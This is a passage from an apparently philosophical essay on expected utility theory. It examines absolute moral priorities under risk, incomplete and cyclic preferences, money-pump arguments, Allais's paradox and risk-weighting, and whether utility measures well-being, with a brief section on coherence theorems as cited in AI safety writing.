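Perhaps Sara exaggerates when she says "any chance", and *W* is very large but finite. With a *W* of one million, she accepts a meal only if its risk is below about one in a million. If no kitchen can show that its risk is that low, she will refuse every meal she believes to be risky, and nobody will be able to tell her apart from someone whose refusal is absolute.

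The same weight could also keep large amounts of comfort from justifying a breach of the law. Suppose her utilities add up over dinners, so that each permitted meal she would otherwise miss is worth 1. It would take more than a million such meals to justify one breach, and a person who eats three meals a day for 80 years eats only 87,600. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes a similar position about pain, in which enough mild suffering could in theory be worse than one case of the most extreme suffering, but the accessible universe could never contain enough of it.

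We can also make the priority exact when outcomes are certain by giving the lesser good diminishing value, so that its total never passes some limit, and making the greater evil bad enough to outweigh that limit. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, saving lives is worth at most 100 in total, however many one saves, and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. It is then never right to do something that is certain to kill an innocent person, but it can be right to run a risk of up to about 10% of killing one to save enough people. These preferences satisfy all four axioms. Lazar and Lee-Stronach have defended an approach like this.

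The approach has an unpleasant consequence when applied to other people. Martin Smith considers headaches that are worth −1 for the first person, −½ for the second, −¼ for the third and so on, with a death worth −2. No number of headaches is as bad as a death, but the third sufferer's headache counts for only a quarter of the first's, and she could reasonably ask why. This objection is much weaker when the lesser good is Sara's own comfort. People often care less about the thousandth dinner than about the first, so she could cap the total value of her dinners at 50 and value a breach at −1,000. She would then never knowingly eat forbidden food for any number of dinners, though she would still accept a small risk of eating it for one good meal.

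Three choices would help us tell which version fits her. In the table, the finite weight is one million, and "equal risk" means that two kitchens are equally likely to serve forbidden food but one cooks better.

| How we represent Sara | Hunger or a one-in-a-billion risk | A 5% or a 20% risk | Equal risk | Axioms broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers | goes hungry | takes the 5% | better cook | continuity |
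| Infinite disutility | goes hungry | doesn't mind | doesn't mind | continuity, independence |
| Large finite weight | eats | takes the 5% | better cook | none |

The infinite version gives implausible answers to the last two choices, so the serious disagreement is about the first one.

### Can an absolute priority survive risk?

Many moral codes contain priorities like Sara's. Kant seems to have thought that one may never lie, even to protect someone from harm. The nineteenth-century legal writer Thomas Starkie thought it was always wrong to deliberately convict an innocent person, no matter how many guilty people one could convict in the process. These rules are clear when we know what an act will do. But driving a friend to the airport might kill a pedestrian, so a code that forbids every risk of killing an innocent person would forbid the drive.

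The natural amendment is to add a threshold, so that an act is wrong only if its probability of breaking the rule is above, say, 0.1%. One objection is that nobody can explain why the threshold should be 0.1% rather than 0.2%. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) raises another objection, about what happens when small risks add up, which philosophers have found harder to answer.

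They imagine two skiers on separate paths down a mountain. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier. Your moral code tells you to shoot a skier who is doing this on purpose and absolutely forbids you to shoot one who has no idea. Suppose your threshold is 10% and each skier, independently, has a 6% chance of being innocent. You may shoot the first skier, and you may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

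1 − 0.94² = 11.6%,

so you may not shoot both. You might answer that the code applies to each shot separately. Then suppose that you are a good enough marksman to hit both skiers with one bullet. That single act carries a risk of 11.6%, and it seems absurd that the number of bullets should make the difference.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied in 2008 that the threshold should apply to each possible victim. Neither skier faces more than a 6% chance of being wronged, so you may shoot both, whether with one bullet or two. But critics found that the problem returns when several small risks fall on the same person, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. The reply also implies that it is better to expose a crowd of people to risks just under the threshold than to expose one person to a risk just above it, even if someone in the crowd is almost sure to suffer.

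Sara can't use this reply, because the same person breaks the same law each time, with no separate victim at each dinner. Suppose she ignores risks below 0.2%, and each of her meals has an independent 0.1% chance of being forbidden. Her threshold permits all of them, so she eats them all. After a year of three meals a day, the chance that she has broken her law at least once is about two in three.

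Lee-Stronach thinks that absolute priorities can survive these objections. His main example is an official who must decide whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. Passengers would like it, but she believes that no amount of passenger satisfaction can justify a pedestrian's death. He gives each outcome two values, one for safety and one for satisfaction, so that she can still distinguish greater risks from smaller ones. With the higher limit, there is a 0.1% chance that pedestrians will be careless, an outcome with a safety value of −1,000. With the old limit, the chance is 45%, but the safety value is only −2. The expected safety values are therefore −1 for raising the limit and −0.9 for keeping it, so she must keep it. Lee-Stronach then adds a threshold, under which she ignores any possibility whose odds against the likeliest alternative are worse than 1 to 99. She now ignores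 the 0.1% chance, which gives raising the limit an expected safety value of 0. Since this is better than −0.9, she raises it.

Lee-Stronach thinks the correct threshold varies from person to person. An official should use the one that would do most for safety if she followed it as a rule, given how much is at stake, how good her information is and how little time she has. This is a sensible reason to ignore conspiracy theories, which would otherwise take up her working day. It is less convincing in the speed-limit case, where she has already done the calculation and ignoring the 0.1% leads her to choose the option with the worse expected result for pedestrians.

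He answers the problem of accumulating risk by requiring a decision-maker to settle first which possibilities she is choosing between. The official might care about the risk to particular groups, such as children at weekends, or about the risk that anyone dies at any time. Once she has divided up the possibilities in one of these ways and applied her threshold, she gets one consistent answer. Sara must similarly decide whether her law applies to each dinner or to her record for the year. This removes the contradiction, but Sara can't use the threshold until she has interpreted the law, and the two interpretations may lead to very different diets.

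Martin Smith argues that probability thresholds have a deeper fault, because we can always divide a possibility into smaller ones. Suppose a friend has a headache and you can give him a pill from a pile of 10 million, of which ten are poisoned and the rest are painkillers. You ignore any risk below one in 5 million. The chance of poisoning him is one in a million, so you shouldn't give him a pill. But if we list each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a chance of one in 10 million, and you may ignore all ten. If we list the painkillers separately too, every outcome falls below the threshold and we have none left to consider. Lee-Stronach's odds avoid this last problem, because the most likely outcome always stays in, but the answer can still change as we divide the outcomes further.

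Smith proposes deciding which risks to ignore by how abnormal they are rather than how improbable. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. If you drive to the pharmacy, sober and in a sound car, and kill somebody, there must be some explanation, such as failed brakes or a person running into the road. If you draw a pill at random and it is one of the poisoned ones, no special explanation is needed. You may therefore ignore the chance of a fatal crash, but not the chance of poison, even if only one pill in a billion is poisoned. Dividing the outcomes more finely doesn't change this, because drawing a particular poisoned pill needs no more explanation than drawing any other. Smith still weighs the remaining risks by their usual probabilities.

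This gives Sara a plausible way to keep her rule strictly and still eat. She can eat at a trusted friend's house, where forbidden food could reach her plate only through a strange mix-up, and still refuse to pick at random from a billion dishes, one of which is forbidden. Smith uses the same distinction to answer the argument about the $10 bill. Crossing a quiet street doesn't commit anyone to accepting a lottery between $10 and death, even at the same odds, because only the death on the street would need explaining.

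But abnormality doesn't add up the way probability does. In Smith's theory, "this happens or that happens" is as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. So if a mix-up at each dinner is abnormal enough to ignore, then so is at least one mix-up during the year, even if that is more likely than not. Smith acknowledges that his theory can allow people to ignore a probable outcome, and finds this troubling. He suggests a stricter threshold when the stakes are high, and adds that the theory permits people to ignore such risks but doesn't require it, so Sara may still choose to stay hungry.

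### Utility for what matters in the context

In *VNM expected utility theory*, the mathematician Andrew Critch proposes keeping all four axioms but reinterpreting what they describe. His example is a person who prefers green socks to red ones but wouldn't give up any chance of immortality to get them. Continuity seems to imply that this person has no real preference about socks. Critch thinks accepting this is harmless if "preference" means a strong preference, one comparable in size to the strongest at stake in the situation. Being indifferent between the socks then means only that the person won't sacrifice any chance of something important for either colour.

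Sara would have one utility function for choices that involve the law and another for choices that don't.

| Outcome | When forbidden food is possible | When all the food is permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted meal | 0 | 5 |
| No meal | 0 | 2 |
| Forbidden meal | −1 | not on the list |

The first column gives dinner and hunger the same utility, zero. On Critch's reading, the two zeros mean only that she won't risk a breach for the sake of dinner, so they no longer misdescribe her, as equal utilities did when we rejected them at the start. Her preferences in each column satisfy continuity, and together the columns serve the same purpose as Hausner's pair of numbers. Critch argues that people with an absolute priority can usually rely on the first column alone, because the second number so rarely decides anything.

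The proposal lets people with absolute convictions use VNM theory, but a single column no longer contains all of a person's preferences over the listed outcomes, as an ordinary utility function does. Somebody who sees only Sara's first column might conclude that she doesn't care whether she eats, so they need to know which context the numbers came from. The old problem that labels can be wrong also remains, so nearly every dinner belongs in the first column unless Sara is allowed to ignore some risks.

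### What people do with values they call sacred

People do say that they have absolute values. In *Protected Values* (1997), Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca asked people about hypothetical actions in five experiments. When people refused to trade a value for anything else, they also tended to say that the amount of harm didn't matter, to feel angry at the idea of a trade, and to deny that any trade was necessary. Infinite disutility fits this indifference to amounts better than Hausner's pairs do, because two breaches are no worse than one under infinite disutility but twice as bad under Hausner's pairs.

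The anger extends to people who merely consider a trade. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock et al., 2000) described a hospital administrator who could either save a boy's life or save the hospital a million dollars. People thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose the boy. When the choice was between the lives of two children, they thought better of him for taking his time. If hesitation hurts a person's reputation, she has a reason to call her values absolute whether or not they are, so we shouldn't infer an infinite *W* from her words alone.

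Offering people money to compromise on a sacred value can make them angrier. Jeremy Ginges and colleagues, in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), presented hypothetical peace deals to about 600 Israeli settlers and more than 1,200 Palestinians. Each deal required a concession over something that many of them held sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Among those who held it sacred, adding a large payment to the deal increased anger and support for violence. A symbolic concession by the other side on one of its own sacred values reduced both. In 2010, Morteza Dehghani and colleagues found a similar backlash among the minority of surveyed Iranians who regarded their country's nuclear programme as sacred.

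These results suggest that offering money can backfire in negotiations, but they don't show that anyone's preferences violate continuity. To someone who holds the land sacred, giving it up for peace and selling it are different histories, and selling it may be worse. Finite utilities, such as −10 for giving it up for peace and −12 for selling it, would explain the anger.

Testing continuity requires offering people small probabilities. Baron and Sarah Leshner did this in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000). They found that people who had called a value absolute were often willing to compromise it when the probability or amount of harm was small, and that some withdrew the absolute claim after trying to think of counterexamples. By "never", most of these respondents seem to have meant something closer to "not for anything you are likely to offer me", though answers to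 hypothetical questions can't rule out that a few meant it literally.

This could still mean either that they gave the value a very large finite weight or that they ignored any risk below some threshold. An interviewer could distinguish the two by changing the size of the benefit. If Sara gives the value a finite weight, she should accept a somewhat higher risk for a feast than for a plain dinner. If she gives it absolute priority but ignores risks below a threshold, the highest risk she accepts should be the same for both meals.

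## Moral conflict, risk and the remaining axioms

In a 1945 lecture, Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had asked his advice during the German occupation of France. The student's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and the student wanted to go to England and fight with the Free French. But his mother lived alone with him, and his leaving would have driven her to despair. Unlike Sara, who knows what her law requires even when it leaves her hungry, the student feels two duties and can't say which matters more. If he has no ranking of the two, he violates completeness, and no single utility function fits his preferences.

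He doesn't find the two options equally good, because lowering the rent on his mother's flat would leave him as torn as before. If he were indifferent, the lower rent would make him prefer to stay, just as a better dessert would settle Sara's choice between two equally good dinners.

Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. *Small amendment arguments* (Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) shows that it is one of three arguments of the same type, and identifies the conditions under which each reveals incompleteness. The paper concludes that such arguments needn't reveal any problem for rational choice, and arguably do so only if the person's ranking is complete. The student's answers about the rent would violate transitivity if his ranking were complete, but they are consistent with an incomplete ranking.

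There are other ways to interpret his hesitation. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) discusses a choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist, and distinguishes the view that such preferences are incomplete from the view that they are indeterminate. On the second view, it may be unsettled which complete ranking the student has. He might also have a ranking that he hasn't discovered yet, but he has already thought about the choice at length, so it would be odd to insist that he must have one.

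The mathematician Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom, because it is hard to accept even as an ideal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers agree that rationality governs the judgements people make but doesn't require them to judge everything. Following Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists add that it must be possible to fill the gaps in those judgements without violating the other axioms.

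### Several utility functions at once

We can represent the student with a set *U* of utility functions instead of one. He ranks a lottery *p* at least as high as *q* only when every function in the set does:

*p* ≽ *q* if and only if Σ *p*(*x*)*u*(*x*) ≥ Σ *q*(*x*)*u*(*x*) for every *u* in *U*.

Aumann had used a single function that gives *p* a higher number than *q* whenever the person prefers *p* to *q*. It also gives different numbers to options he has no preference between, so we can't recover his preferences from it. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that a set of functions can represent preferences without this problem if the preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity, whether or not they are complete.

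The student needs only two utility functions, one that gives more weight to his mother and one that gives more weight to France. Sartre mentioned that the student might get stuck in a Spanish camp on the way to England, which would help neither his mother nor France.

| Outcome | More weight on his mother | More weight on France |
|---|---|---|
| He stays | 10 | 6 |
| He stays, at a lower rent | 11 | 7 |
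| He reaches England | 6 | 10 |
| He gets stuck in a Spanish camp | 0 | 0 |

The two functions rank staying and reaching England in opposite orders, even with the lower rent. A benefit that added 5 to both values for staying would make him prefer to stay, since 15 and 11 are higher than 6 and 10. The risk of the journey can have the same effect. If he has only a 50% chance of reaching England, leaving is worth 3 on one function and 5 on the other, less than the 10 and 6 for staying. He prefers to stay whenever the chance is below 60% and has no preference above that.

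Neither duty has priority here, unlike in the two-number ranking we used for the strict Sara, which put the law first and used comfort only to break ties.

The student may also be unsure of his chance of reaching England. *The shape of incomplete preferences* represents such people with a set of pairs, each containing a probability function and a utility function. Deleting the completeness axiom gives this result only with a stronger assumption that the value of a prize doesn't depend on the circumstances in which one receives it. Mr Smith's preferences violate that assumption, because he would find money a burden if his wife died.

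Using several functions has the odd consequence that someone may have to prefer a gamble to an option even though he prefers neither of the gamble's results to that option. Suppose the student could join a Resistance group nearby and visit his mother on Sundays, a compromise worth 7 on both functions. He has no preference between this and staying at home, or between this and going to England. But a coin toss between home and England is worth 8 on both functions, so he must prefer the toss to the compromise.

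Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, objects to this consequence with the example of a consumer who trades apples and oranges. He proposes that anyone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. He proves that this principle conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, and he develops a theory that keeps the principle and weakens independence. The coin toss is easier to defend if one of the student's two functions is correct and he doesn't know which, because the toss is then better whichever one it is. If neither is correct, it's less clear what the student gains from the toss.

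### A money pump against circular preferences

Philosophers often defend the axioms with money pumps. A money pump is a series of offers that leads someone, acting on her own preferences, to pay for something she could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022) opens *Money-Pump Arguments* with a job candidate who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one because it pays more. The dean charges him $20 for each swap. After three swaps he has his first contract back and is $60 poorer.

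Moral preferences can form the same kind of cycle. A hospital administrator is choosing among three policies for sharing out a scarce drug. A fair policy treats all patients alike and saves 50 of them, a mixed policy gives some groups priority and saves 55, and a harsh policy excludes one group and saves 60. She lets fairness decide when the difference is five lives, but thinks ten lives matter more than fairness. So she prefers fair to mixed, mixed to harsh, and harsh to fair. The philosopher Larry Temkin argues that such preferences can be reasonable because different considerations may matter in different comparisons. Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better" means.

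*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the usual pump works only on people who treat each choice as their last. If the administrator knew that someone would offer her the harsh policy, then the mixed one, and then the fair one for a fee, she would see that accepting the second offer leads to paying the fee. She would stop at the harsh policy and lose nothing.

But a different series works even if she thinks ahead. The hospital starts with the fair policy, and she knows that these offers are coming:

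1. She can pay a small fee to keep the fair policy for good.
2. If she declines, she can switch to the mixed policy for good.
3. If she declines again, she can switch to the harsh policy or keep the fair one for free.

She would switch to the harsh policy at the third offer. Her choice at the second offer is therefore between the mixed and harsh policies, and she would take the mixed one. That makes her first choice one between the fair policy with a fee and the mixed policy, so she pays the fee. She could have kept the fair policy for free by declining the first two offers and choosing it at the third.

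Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, prefer pumps in which the recommended choice ends the series. Earlier pumps for people with foresight relied on the implausible assumption that someone who had already chosen irrationally would still trust herself to choose rationally later.

The administrator might resolve in advance to keep the fair policy. But at the third offer she would prefer the harsh policy, so keeping the fair one would mean acting against her preference. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this irrational and denies that a past plan gives her any reason to stick to it. That seems right for a mere plan, but less so if she has promised her patients to keep the fair policy. Once the descriptions of the outcomes include the promise and she ranks breaking it last, her preferences are no longer cyclic.

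### A money pump against the student

Suppose the student now has a job near his mother. He can keep it, or resign and get a place on a boat to England. After resigning, he can board the boat or go back to his employer, who will rehire him at a lower wage. Staying at the lower wage is worth 9 and 5 on his two functions. He has no preference between this and England, so his preferences allow him to resign and then go back, which leaves him with a lower wage than he could have kept.

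The student can avoid a loss in this pump by boarding the boat. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) suggests a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down, which guarantees that he won't lose. Under this policy, once the student has given up his job at the old wage, he won't take it back at a lower one.

This policy never requires him to act against a preference. If it did, it would rule out the lower-paid job because that job is worse than his old one, and he would have to go to England, which he likes even less than the lower-paid job. By transitivity, England would also be worse than the old job. He would have foreseen that resigning could only make things worse, so he wouldn't have resigned. The proof assumes that his strict preferences are transitive, that he knows which offers are coming and that he can work backwards from them.

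*Money-Pump Arguments* contains a longer series of choices designed to force a loss. The student can accept a slightly lower wage at once. If he declines, he can accept an even lower wage, and if he declines that, he can take a comfortable boat to England. If he declines all three, he can choose between his old wage and an uncomfortable boat.

The argument relies on a rule of precaution. Under this rule, he should not give up an option for a later choice that might leave him with a worse version of it and can't give him anything he prefers. At the end, he might choose the uncomfortable boat, so he should take the comfortable one before then. One step earlier, he might accept the even lower wage. To avoid that, he should accept the slightly lower wage at the start, although he could have had his old wage by declining everything else.

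Thornley's policy makes this precaution unnecessary. If the student turns down the comfortable boat, he won't take the uncomfortable one, so he can safely wait for his old wage. Gustafsson replies that the comfortable boat has gone by then and should no longer affect his choice. They disagree about whether people may use past choices to decide between options when they prefer neither. Thornley has the better case here, because the student loses nothing he prefers by remembering what he turned down. The administrator, by contrast, would have to override a preference to stick to her plan.

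The policy does not complete the student's preferences, because he behaves as if he preferred England to the lower-paid job only after turning down the old wage. If his employer had cut his pay before he had any choice, he could have kept the job at the lower wage.

### Are there coherence theorems?

Writers on AI safety often claim that "coherence theorems" show that any agent which doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley found no theorem that shows this among those usually cited. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey derive utilities from axioms and don't involve dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money pumps also involve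 dominated strategies, but they depend on assumptions that people can reasonably reject.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies. Someone who keeps what she has whenever she can't decide can lose out. Lederman's consumer, for example, might refuse to trade two oranges for four apples, and later refuse to trade two apples for four oranges. If she had accepted both trades, she would have two more of each fruit.

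But if she knows that both trades are coming, she can compare whole plans. She prefers accepting both to refusing both, and she doesn't need to decide how many apples an orange is worth. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports Thornley's position and gives theorems about when agents with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies. If she doesn't know what offers to expect, it is harder for her to avoid the loss, but we also have less reason to blame her preferences for it.

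Thornley also doubts the money pumps for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for them assume completeness. The objection is correct for the full axioms, but the pump against the administrator doesn't need completeness, because she strictly prefers one policy in each pair.

Experiments suggest that people's actual preferences may be harder to defend than the student's. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) finds incompleteness and intransitivity together in people's choices under uncertainty. Most theories drop either completeness or transitivity and keep the other, and no model that drops both has yet been tested against data. Thornley's policy wouldn't reliably protect someone whose strict preferences run in a circle, because his proof requires strict preferences to be transitive.

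### Allais's choices

The best-known challenge to independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In 1953 he described two choices between lotteries, each of which we can represent as a draw from 100 tickets.

| Lottery | 1 ticket | 10 tickets | 89 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
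| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 because L1 guarantees a million dollars. They also prefer L4 to L3, since they will probably win nothing either way and L4 has the bigger prize. But L1 and L2 pay the same as each other on the last 89 tickets, and so do L3 and L4. By independence, those tickets shouldn't affect either choice. On the first 11 tickets, L1 pays the same as L3, and L2 pays the same as L4, so a person who prefers L1 to L2 should prefer L3 to L4.

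An official planning a rescue might have similar preferences about lives. If she can be certain of saving a village, she may feel she owes its people that certainty. If every plan will probably fail, she may try to save as many people as she can.

Defenders of expected utility can redescribe the outcomes, as we did for the parent with the coin. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than just winning nothing. This is a good answer for people who would feel regret or think they had wronged the villagers. But some people have Allais's preferences without any such feeling or belief.

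The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that these people can be rational. On her view, someone's preferences depend on how much she wants each outcome, how likely it is, and how much weight she gives to the worse possibilities. Two people with the same desires and beliefs may reasonably differ in how much security they would give up for a chance of something better.

Her formula starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of getting at least that much. For outcomes ordered from worst to best,

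*u*(*x*₁) + *r*(*P*₂)[*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)] + … + *r*(*P*ₙ)[*u*(*x*ₙ) − *u*(*x*ₙ₋₁)],

where *P*ᵢ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as *x*ᵢ. If *r*(*P*) = *P*, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have *r*(*P*) = *P*², so that she gives a 50% chance of an improvement only a quarter of its full value.

Let *u* be 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. With *r*(*P*) = *P*², L1 is worth 1, and L2 is worth

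0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × (2 − 1) = 0.9901.

L3 is worth 0.11², or 0.0121, and L4 is worth 0.10² × 2, or 0.02. So this person prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, as many people do.

The theory affects how we interpret Sara's 90% cutoff. If she weights risks in this way, then being indifferent between hunger and a 90% chance of the permitted meal gives hunger a utility of 0.9², or 0.81, instead of 0.9. We can't tell from a standard gamble whether she minds hunger more or is more cautious, but we could find out by asking her a second question. What chance of the permitted meal, with the forbidden one otherwise, would be just as good as an even chance of the permitted meal or no meal? The answer is 95% under expected utility and about 93% under the squared rule.

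Gustafsson also uses a money pump against preferences like Allais's, and we can apply it to the person with the squared rule. She has $1 million, and there is an 11% chance that someone will offer to swap it for a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. She will accept the offer if it comes, because the gamble is then worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. But before she knows whether it will come, her situation is equivalent to L2, which is worth only 0.9901. If her utility is proportional to money up to a million, keeping $995,000 for certain is worth 0.995, so she would pay $5,000 to prevent the offer, even though she could keep the whole million by declining it.

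Thornley's policy doesn't help her, because she would strictly prefer the gamble when the offer came. A defender of Buchak's theory could say that she pays the $5,000 to prevent a later choice that looks bad to her now, much as someone might pay to avoid temptation. This explains why she pays, but Gustafsson objects to the preferences that make paying necessary. Whether those preferences are irrational depends on whether she should judge a plan as a whole or judge each choice when she comes to it.

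### Which axioms the pumps support

The money-pump arguments for different axioms need different assumptions. All of them depend on the assumption that a preference is irrational if it could lead to a loss in some possible situation, even if nobody ever offers the trades that would cause the loss.

| Requirement | What the argument assumes |
|---|---|
| No circles of strict preference | People think ahead, consider only the options still open, and would pay at least a little for what they prefer |
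| No reversals, such as preferring A to B but preferring B to A when each is mixed with C | The same |
| Completeness | The same, plus the rule of precaution |
| Full transitivity | The assumptions for avoiding circles, plus completeness and a principle about when one option beats another |
| Full independence | The assumptions for avoiding circles, plus completeness, transitivity and a similar principle for lotteries |
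| Continuity | Completeness, transitivity and independence, plus a ban on some payments that aren't sure losses |

The argument for continuity is weaker because it doesn't end in a sure loss. The strict Sara would pay a fixed sum to remove even the smallest risk of forbidden food, but she gets a slightly safer dinner in return, so *Money-Pump Arguments* describes this as almost a money pump.

The arguments against circles and reversals are the most convincing, because they don't depend on completeness or the rule of precaution. But the administrator can avoid the money pump without deciding exactly how many lives fairness is worth. She could still prefer the harsh policy to the fair one, since she thinks ten lives matter more than fairness, and admit that she can't compare either with the mixed policy. Her preferences would then be incomplete, like the student's, but not circular, and Thornley's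 policy would protect her.

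## Whether VNM utility measures a person's good

Suppose Sara's preferences satisfy all four axioms, so she has a VNM utility function. We can use it to measure how well her life is going only if two further things are true. Her life must go better whenever she gets what she prefers, or the function will rank her possible lives in the wrong order. The differences in utility must also match the differences in how good those lives are for her, which someone could doubt even if they accept the ranking.

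### The stranger who recovers

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) sorts theories of well-being into three groups. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the life that best fulfils her desires. On objective list theories, some things, such as knowledge or being a good parent, are good for people whether or not they want them.

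VNM utility fits most easily with the simplest desire-fulfilment theory, which counts all of a person's desires. Parfit rejects that theory because of an example in which he meets a stranger with a disease believed to be fatal and strongly wants him to be cured. They never meet again, and Parfit never learns that the stranger later recovers. If all desires count, the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which is hard to believe. His VNM utility should still be higher if the stranger recovers, because he prefers that outcome, but the higher utility does not mean that he benefits.

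We could count only desires about one's own life, as Parfit's Success Theory does. He applies it to a parent in exile who can get no news of his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, this isn't bad for the parent, however much he wanted the child to live. But if his children's lives go badly because of mistakes he made in preparing them for life, his own life has gone worse even if he never finds out, because he wanted to be a successful parent and wasn't. His VNM utility is lower in both cases, but on this theory his well-being is lower only in the second.

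Parfit argues that wanting to be a person whose children do well isn't really a desire about one's own life, so it can't be used to show that the avalanche affects one's own good. When Parfit cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where someone later did so, but nothing has happened to Confucius.

Sara's wish to keep her law is about her own life. If a kitchen secretly served her forbidden food for years, the Success Theory implies that the kitchen harmed her, even if she died believing she had never broken the law.

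| If Sara's good consists in | Better evening for her | Does her VNM utility give the right order? |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Forbidden meal | No |
| Getting whatever she prefers | Hunger | Yes |
| Getting what she prefers for her own life | Hunger | Not always, because she cares about other things too |
| Having the things on an objective list | Depends on whether faithfulness is on the list | Only if she prefers what is on the list |

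Parfit also argues against measuring well-being by adding up fulfilled desires. If someone addicted you to a drug that is neither pleasant nor painful, and supplied it for life, you would wake every morning with an intense desire for an injection and fulfil it at once. If each fulfilled desire added to your well-being, the addiction would make your life much better. Parfit thinks it more plausible to count only preferences about whole lives or large parts of them, and you would probably prefer a life without the drug. VNM utility suits this version of the theory because it applies to whole outcomes and doesn't increase with each desire fulfilled within them.

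VNM utility is less helpful as a measure of a person's good when a choice would change the person's preferences. Suppose Sara would be glad of her choice whether she stayed in her religion or left it. Parfit discusses a smaller choice of this kind, between going to a party and reading *King Lear* at home. He thinks if he would be only mildly glad to have chosen the party but very glad to have chosen the play, the play gives him the better evening. To say the same about Sara, we would have to compare the strength of her preferences as a believer with that of the preferences she would have after leaving, but the two sets of preferences have separate VNM functions with no common unit.

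### Self-sacrifice and Ng's list

If a person's good is whatever she prefers, she can't knowingly sacrifice it. Suppose a soldier chooses a painful death to save her comrades. If all her preferences count, she has chosen the best life available to her, and people who praise her sacrifice are mistaken. The Success Theory counts only preferences about her own life, so it leaves room for a sacrifice if she simply wanted the others to live. But she may also have wanted to be a loyal comrade, which is a preference about her own life, and then it is less clear how much she gave up.

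Economists can avoid this result by separating welfare from preference. In *From preference to happiness*, Ng (2003) writes that the two may differ because of imperfect knowledge, imperfect rationality or concern for the welfare of others. The students who chose the longer cold-water trial were mistaken about which trial hurt less. The soldier was concerned for other people. Someone who knows he will need money in old age but saves nothing because he gives his future welfare too little weight is irrational.

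Ng calls these reasons exhaustive, but this is true by definition, because he counts as "irrational" any departure from welfare, meaning happiness, that the other two reasons don't explain. Sara knows that the forbidden meal would be more pleasant, and her hunger does nobody else any good, so she counts as irrational. Here that means only that she gave up some happiness and nobody else gained any. In *Happiness* (2022), Ng separately defends the claim that only happiness has intrinsic value, which gives readers who accept it a reason to criticise Sara. Those who reject it can say that the list needs a fourth reason, which is that people may care about something besides anyone's happiness.

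### The missing zero

Desire-satisfaction utilitarians think we should maximise total desire satisfaction. Pruss (2025), in *Desire, preference, and utilitarianism*, points out that this requires a zero point, because on their view adding a person is good if her satisfaction is positive and bad if it is negative. A person's preferences don't determine a zero point, because the zero of a VNM scale is arbitrary.

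Suppose one policy leads to a population of two people with a utility of 5 each, and another leads to three people with a utility of 4 each. The totals are 10 and 12, so the larger population seems better. If we subtract 3 from each person's utility, the totals are 4 and 3, and the smaller population seems better. The ranking can't reverse like this when the same people exist under both policies, because moving the zero then changes both totals by the same amount.

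We could set the zero at a life that the person ranks equal to never having existed. But that ranking may reflect more than her own good. Sara might prefer never having lived to living comfortably while breaking her religious law every day. Her preference would give the comfortable life a negative number, even if that life would be good for her.

Pruss adds that preferences don't show how much people want things. Suppose two people both prefer a brownie to ice cream, and these are the only outcomes. Their preferences over lotteries are then identical, since each wants a higher chance of the brownie. One of them may still want it far more, and if there is only one brownie, a utilitarian should give it to him. Pruss concludes that the utilitarian needs to know the mental intensity of desires, and doubts that these intensities have numerical values. The cold-water students did rate their discomfort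 on a dial, but it's hard to know whether one student's 6 felt the same as another's.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that seemed to justify adding up VNM utilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for a fixed population with three conditions:

1. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall satisfies the VNM axioms.
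2. For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person satisfies the axioms too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (Economists call this the strong Pareto principle.)

The theorem says that we can then choose a VNM utility function *u*ᵢ for each person *i* so that the overall ranking of lotteries follows the total

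Σᵢ Σₓ *p*(*x*)*u*ᵢ(*x*).

The inner sum is person *i*'s expected utility from the lottery *p*, and the outer sum adds these up over everyone. Harsanyi wrote about people's preferences rather than what is good for them, and this distinction makes a big difference for Sara.

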